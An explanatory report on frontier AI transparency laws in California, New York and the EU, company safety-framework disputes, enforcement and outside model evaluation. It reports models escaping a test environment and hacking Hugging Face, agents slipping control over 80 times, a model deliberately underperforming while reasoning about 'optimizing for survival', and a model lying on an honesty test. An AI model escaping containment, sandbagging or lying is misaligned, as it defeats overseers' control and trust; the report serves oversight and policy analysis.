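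Most of the few dozen incidents that Anthropic counted with Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents. If foreign spies stole the weights of a leading model, the company might not have to report the theft as one until someone was hurt.

These reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because so few companies are above the limits, the report may have to be vague to keep readers from identifying them.

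### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, which legislators then strengthened. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

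The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's computing and revenue limits and requires the same four summaries, almost word for word, so the two laws should produce much the same public documents. However, New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas under SB 53 it only has to describe how the company "approaches" them.

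New York requires companies to give its regulator more than California does. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. They need the regulator's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. They must also file a statement identifying their main owners and help pay for the new office that will run the scheme. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

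That office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which can make detailed rules and might use them to specify what an adequate summary contains. That would do more for readers than a higher fine. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections. The final version also leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

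### Europe's confidential reports

The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, including those of American companies. It treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models with comparable capabilities. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

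The Act is vague about how to do this, so 13 independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and the major Chinese companies have not signed, but the Act still binds them if they offer their models in Europe.

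Under the Code, a company gives its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The model report must document how the company identified and analysed the risks, justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable, and include any available reports by outside evaluators. The company must also set measurable criteria for acceptable risk in advance. The AI Office should therefore be able to see what results would have led the company to judge the risks unacceptable. Readers could not learn this from any of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined.

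The Code also requires testing by independent evaluators. A company can avoid this only by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

The public is entitled to much less. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model report only if the model may pose more risk than comparable models already available in the EU, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Businesses that build on a model can obtain documentation of its abilities and limitations, and the company must answer their requests for further necessary information within 14 days.

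A company can therefore look secretive to the public and still be fairly open with the regulator. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. But if it has a model above the European limit and is keeping its promises under the Code, the Commission has a detailed report on that model.

Confidential reports are useful only if the regulator can act on them. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could also compare a company's confidential report with its public system card and ask about any differences, though the public might never learn the answers.

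Europe also has a gap for internal models, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies that follow the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Act may never require a report on a model that stays inside the company.

### The three laws compared

The table shows the minimum for a large company. "Confidential" means that the company must inform the regulator but not the public. The European column assumes that the company follows the Code.

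| Item | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish, in detail | Confidential; publish a summary in some cases |
| Test results | Publish a summary; full results voluntary | Publish a summary; full results voluntary | Confidential; publish a summary in some cases |
| Test methods | Publish a summary of the assessments; details voluntary | Publish a summary of the assessments; details voluntary | Confidential |
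| Third-party reports | Publish the extent of involvement; reports voluntary | Publish the extent of involvement; reports voluntary | Confidential |
| Internal models | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | No clear duty to report on a model that is never released |
| Incidents | Confidential, within 15 days | Confidential, within 72 hours | Confidential |

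The American laws also allow companies to redact what they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets. None of the three laws guarantees public access to full results, detailed methods or outside evaluators' own reports, which an independent expert would most want to see.

### The fight over a national rule

The United States has no federal law that makes companies publish their safety tests. President Trump wants to limit what the states can require. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that raised the possibility of suing states over AI laws his administration considered excessive, and in March 2026 the White House called on Congress to override state AI laws with federal law.

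The two disclosure laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are nearly the same, and Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their work on the first when they prepare for the second. The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules, is reasonable in general but a weak objection to these two laws. Both states also allow their regulators to accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though no such standard existed when Davis Polk wrote its analysis.

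Federal preemption of state laws could increase or reduce transparency, depending on what replaces them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

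Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require model cards, safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. It would go further than SB 53 on auditing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, which preempts less state law, according to another statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Replacing SB 53 with this bill might therefore mean that the information companies give the public is checked more thoroughly but is harder for employees to correct.

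Senators were discussing a stronger law in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. This matters for disclosure because a government that runs the tests will have its own results to publish or withhold.

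Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had still not passed a federal disclosure law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### When companies ask for regulation

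OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to make companies monitor for serious incidents during training and testing, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

One suspicion is that OpenAI wanted to make life harder for its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems. Kimura argued that the costs could create a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage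 teams often cannot".

How much the new duties would protect established companies from competition depends on who has to comply. If California kept its $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. A rule for every company that trains a frontier model would be harder on newcomers, but it would also cover well-funded start-ups below the threshold, which SB 53 now largely exempts.

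The better monitoring that OpenAI proposes would help a company discover incidents, but the public would learn of them only if the company chose to publish them or the law required it. To let outsiders see more, California would have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident or make some of the reports public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require frontier companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry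 shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a small rival could, but the waiting period would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The plan would also go further than SB 53 in overseeing internal models, because evaluators inside a lab could examine a model while the company was still deciding how to use it. Whether the public learned anything would depend on what the law allowed those evaluators to publish.

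## How published promises are checked and disputed

SB 53 requires a large company to follow its own safety framework, but doesn't assign anyone to check routinely that it does. In practice, a check begins when someone outside the company notices that a new model's system card doesn't match the framework. That person complains publicly, the company replies, and a regulator may act. The complaint often comes from the Midas Project, whose Watchtower website tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them.

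An outsider can catch a company breaking a promise this way only if the promise was specific enough to break and the company then published enough to reveal it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one, which simulates attacks on a whole network, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered such scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous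 enough to warrant the rating, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

A High rating calls for safeguards against hackers who misuse the model, which OpenAI described at length. The framework also provides for safeguards in case the model itself deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that the High rating also triggered this second set of safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

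Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own card. About 29 pages in, the company described a system that had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months. The system reviewed the models' work only afterwards, so it could not stop harm. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read to require these safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading it had not broken its promise. OpenAI told Nolan that it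 was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Several people who read the framework did not find its wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This may be the best criticism, because it holds whichever reading is right. A company that decides what a rule means when it already has a model to release will be tempted to choose the meaning that allows the release.

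OpenAI's reading also leaves open whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company admitted it had no robust way to measure. OpenAI instead relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

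The card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. These results are compatible, because a model can have more autonomy than its predecessor without having enough to be dangerous.

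OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model deserved that rating, yet it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model rarely misbehaved, and Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception in its tests, so the model was not necessarily likely to turn on the company. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had evaluated before, and that it sometimes deliberately did badly on biology or chemistry questions, occasionally while reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

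In July two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which made OpenAI's February argument look much weaker. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. These were newer models, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and it could no longer easily use its narrower reading to argue that the safeguards weren't required.

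The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest rating. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified strong enough protections. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached it. OpenAI did not answer directly and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, but acknowledged the wording left room for dispute. The framework refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

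OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a Critical rating for hacking in September. Within days, the Midas Project made another complaint, alleging that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A complaint about a missing document should be easier to settle than one about what a sentence means, although the two sides can still disagree about whether part of a long system card counts as the assessment.

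### A broken limit, an old test and a changed rule

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a promise meant, but xAI made a promise that needed no interpretation. In August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul, xAI published a safety framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false.

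About a week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This is partly reasonable, since someone who asks for a sorting function isn't relying on the model for facts. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, and users need to be able to trust it when it says whether it ran the tests. If xAI thought coding models needed a different limit, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier.

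xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the test. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on it until it passed. The score alone can't distinguish between these. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Now that it is, a similar release would give a regulator a much simpler case than OpenAI's, because the regulator could compare two numbers.

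The dispute with Google was over whether an old safety test still applied to a new product. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on a problem. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

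A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model, and that for seven days people were using a frontier model while Google cited tests of the previous one.

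The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove which model Google was using. The two scores also exaggerate the change, because a model given more thinking time should do better even if it is otherwise unchanged. Still, a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance, whatever its cause. If Google did run further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but the public could not see the results and had to rely on Google's account.

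Anthropic changed its rules openly, so comparing its system card with its current framework would reveal no breach. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The much more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained separate and voluntary. The third version of that policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

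Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change, telling TIME magazine that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Another defence is Karnofsky's account of how the old policy put pressure on the company's judgment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

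The separate compliance framework is harder to excuse. Anthropic had supported SB 53 on the grounds that it would make companies explain how they assess and reduce risk, and then, if Gallagher's description is fair, gave the state the vaguer of its two explanations. One innocent reason for keeping two documents is that a company may want to experiment with ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time it revises one. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so the state could probably object if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

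### What the authorities have done

Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, no authority appears to have announced a finding or a fine. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that month that his office was "beefing up" its expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

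The Hugging Face attack provoked a much stronger response. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Officials therefore turned to their general powers. On 3 August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the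 same time, reports appeared of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Duball describes the inquiry as likely to escalate (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. But the central accusation resembles the Midas Project's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies.

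Unlike a watchdog, a regulator can demand unpublished evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody could have found that number by comparing a framework with a system card. But Bonta says OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

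No court has yet tested these allegations. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office. The objection to being singled out has some merit. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes by July. The other developers' silence doesn't show that they had none. If only the companies that disclose incidents are sued, their competitors will learn to disclose less.

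Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, had already brought a wider suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, they request a court order, not damages. Only the Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53, but private groups can sue under the unfair competition law if they can show that they lost money or property themselves. That could be difficult for groups whose main complaint is about risks to everybody.

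By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

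Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests, so the Commission may not be able to use its new powers here. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could penalise a company for a poor report on a released model but not for an unreleased model that broke into somebody else's computers.

### What insiders can add

Outsiders can compare only what a company publishes, but an employee may know that a team ran a test after the company had decided to launch, or that the model card leaves out a colleague's objection.

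In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to stop punishing staff for criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept that staff might go public if nothing else worked. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

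SB 53 grants part of this. A company may not retaliate against a protected employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The law also helps with the problem that the 2024 letter described. It makes a company's framework a legal duty, so breaking a published promise may now be illegal, and an employee who reports it has a better claim to protection.

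However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group. A member of a safety team probably qualifies, but a product engineer who discovered that a published claim was false might not qualify under this law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

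Some insiders resign, such as David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. By early October 2026 he had left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Few people were better placed than Robinson to know how OpenAI turned its test results into published claims, so Robinson's criticism should make readers of those reports more careful. But because the criticism is about the company's culture, readers can't use it to identify which claims to doubt. OpenAI's reply is just as general, though the company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September lends the reply some support. Outsiders could check a departing employee's criticism only if the employee named a test, a date or a missing result, and confidentiality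 agreements usually cover those details.

Former employees can at least show that a company knew about a problem. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one of the topics they worked on there was models hacking their way through the systems around them. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Such statements help a regulator argue that an incident was foreseeable.

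### Whether binding promises become vaguer

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's compliance framework looks like an example. OpenAI's plan to write its narrower reading into the Preparedness Framework may be another, although the company would call this correcting a mistake. Unfortunately, xAI's experience also gives companies a reason to be vague, because its embarrassment came from having published a clear number.

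The law can't be the whole explanation, though. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording in companies' frameworks before SB 53 existed. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, not from the document it had written for the state, so fear of a fine is an unlikely motive. Kaplan's explanation fits the facts better: competition, which would weaken promises even if no law enforced them.

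Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary of the argument, the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Recent experience supports this, since a law requiring the tests that Claude Mythos Preview outgrew would now be producing reassuring paperwork or meaningless alarms.

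Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but objects to letting the companies write them. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules that companies follow in their financial statements, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

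The comparison with accounting is useful but limited. Accountants broadly agree on how to count money, but an independent board for AI would have no settled methods to draw on when writing rules about loss of control.

A law could also specify what a promise must include and let the company decide the details. For each risk, the company would have to name the test it uses, the result that would trigger action and the action it would take, and it could not weaken any of these for a model it was about to release. Legislators would not have to choose a single test, so most of Ball's objection would not apply. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to state in its framework how it would measure long-range autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The European Code of Practice already asks companies for something similar, but they provide it only in confidence.

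Companies could still choose lenient limits under such a law. xAI's lenient limit allowed a model to lie in half of the cases on an honesty test, but anyone who read the framework could see that and object.

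## Testing and auditing by outside organisations

Readers who compare a company's safety framework with its system card can use only what the company has published. Outside evaluators can use the model itself, often before release, and may see evidence that the card omits. In return, they accept limits on what they can examine and disclose. Companies describe very different arrangements as external testing, so readers need to know the terms to judge how much weight to give a good result.

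### From contract to report

OpenAI described its arrangements for outside testing of GPT-5.5 at length when it answered the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

OpenAI's outside evaluators start by signing a non-disclosure agreement that covers what they learn before a model is released. They then have to keep that information confidential within their own organisations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

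Evaluators usually get access to the model through a connection that lets them send prompts and read the answers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied early snapshots as well as the final candidates for launch. It gave at least some evaluators a helpful-only version, and it let those who needed it read the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Evaluators could run more tests than ordinary customers, but OpenAI still capped the number. A cap makes it hard to rule out rare failures, because doing so takes thousands of runs.

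The company also has to decide whether to keep the evaluator's prompts. If it does, the prompts could end up in the training data for its next model and inflate that model's score. OpenAI deletes evaluators' data on request when technically feasible, and Google says it doesn't log it. Companies that sign the European Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse the data without the evaluator's permission.

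Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. None had continuous access to GPT-5.5 for more than three weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, nobody has disclosed how long evaluators had with many other models.

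Some evaluators receive confidential documents. OpenAI showed AISI the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, which made it easier to look for weaknesses. An evaluator without such information may spend its first few days working out what the company already knows.

After testing, the evaluator writes up its findings, and the company reviews them and may publish some version of them in the system card. Evaluators finished testing Meta's model Muse Spark before wide internal use, which was not the case for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testing first is better because a finding that a model tries to evade monitoring is most useful before staff connect the model to the company's own systems.

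### Who does the testing, and who pays

METR studies how well models work on their own and whether they might escape human control. Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance. SecureBio specialises in biology and Irregular in hacking, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI try to break through safeguards. Companies tend to hire the same groups. Apollo, for example, tested GPT-5.5, Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a flaw in its methods could affect what three companies say about their models.

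METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free model access and tokens (credits for using their models). OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline. Google also pays its evaluators. In the July index, OpenAI listed METR and two government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It did not list Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular under either heading, but it reported no governance ties with them.

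Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct pressure, but a firm that gets its income from a few AI companies still wants them to hire it again.

In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head acknowledges that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It accepts donations from employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if these make up less than half its funding. It also has to recruit researchers whom AI companies could pay far more. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

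Companies may influence outside evaluators more through access than through money. One person quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can still test public ones but can no longer warn anyone before a release.

Companies have let such access lapse before. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch. Access has improved a good deal since that post. The reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include some from partnerships on GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without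 the developers' involvement.

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator's right to publish matters most when its findings are unwelcome to the developer. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey found several arrangements for publication, and OpenAI used four of them for a single model, GPT-5.

OpenAI let evaluators publish results without its approval only if the results came from tests of the released model. This was a small concession, since other customers could test that model too. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from tests run before release, and the company could redact their text. METR published its full report on GPT-5 this way.

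In other cases OpenAI wrote its own summary and asked the evaluator to check its facts. An evaluator can correct a wrong number this way, but may not be able to make the company include a finding that the summary omits. OpenAI also published excerpts that it and the evaluator had agreed on, and it had the final say over what went into the system card.

The table compares what companies disclosed about their terms in the two editions.

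| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four arrangements above | The same four; some findings stay private |
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review; company also writes a summary | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Company writes up the findings and doesn't name the evaluators | Company writes a summary, has the final say and names the evaluators |
| Meta | No information | Names the evaluators but not the publication terms |
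| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review | No information |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish freely after release | No outside testing before release |

The main improvement is that Google and Meta now name their evaluators, so readers can at least ask them questions. None of the companies clearly gave evaluators more freedom to publish. The comparison is rough because the two editions cover different models and xAI didn't answer the 2026 questionnaire. Google's longest period of outside access fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks, but Google regards Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update to an earlier model, and an update might need less testing.

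Another option in the 2026 questionnaire was for companies to promise in advance to reproduce an evaluator's own report, unredacted, in the model card. None of the three companies that answered the question chose it. A company could reasonably worry that such a report would contain the working steps of an attack, but it could agree beforehand on what the evaluator must leave out. Readers would then know that the company hadn't removed a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

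METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw chains of thought and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

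METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This simple practice is useful because readers don't have to guess whether a company removed the worst finding, though they still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

Individuals who look for jailbreaks for prize money often have less freedom to disclose what they find. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's biology questions with a single jailbreak, and required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part. It makes sense to keep a working attack secret, but the public can't learn how many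 people succeeded unless the company tells them.

### What an evaluator can conclude

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, so that a company could state its terms briefly and readers would know what they meant.

At the lowest access level, AL1, the evaluator has what researchers call black-box access: it can send prompts and read the outputs, perhaps with the chain of thought, but learns little else about the model. Getting the model to do something dangerous shows that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

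AL2 adds a limited view inside the model and substantial information about it. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 700 runs to have an even chance of seeing one "yes", but can read the 0.1% from a single run if the probabilities are visible. The advantage is smaller for long tasks, because a model can do the same thing through many sequences of words. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

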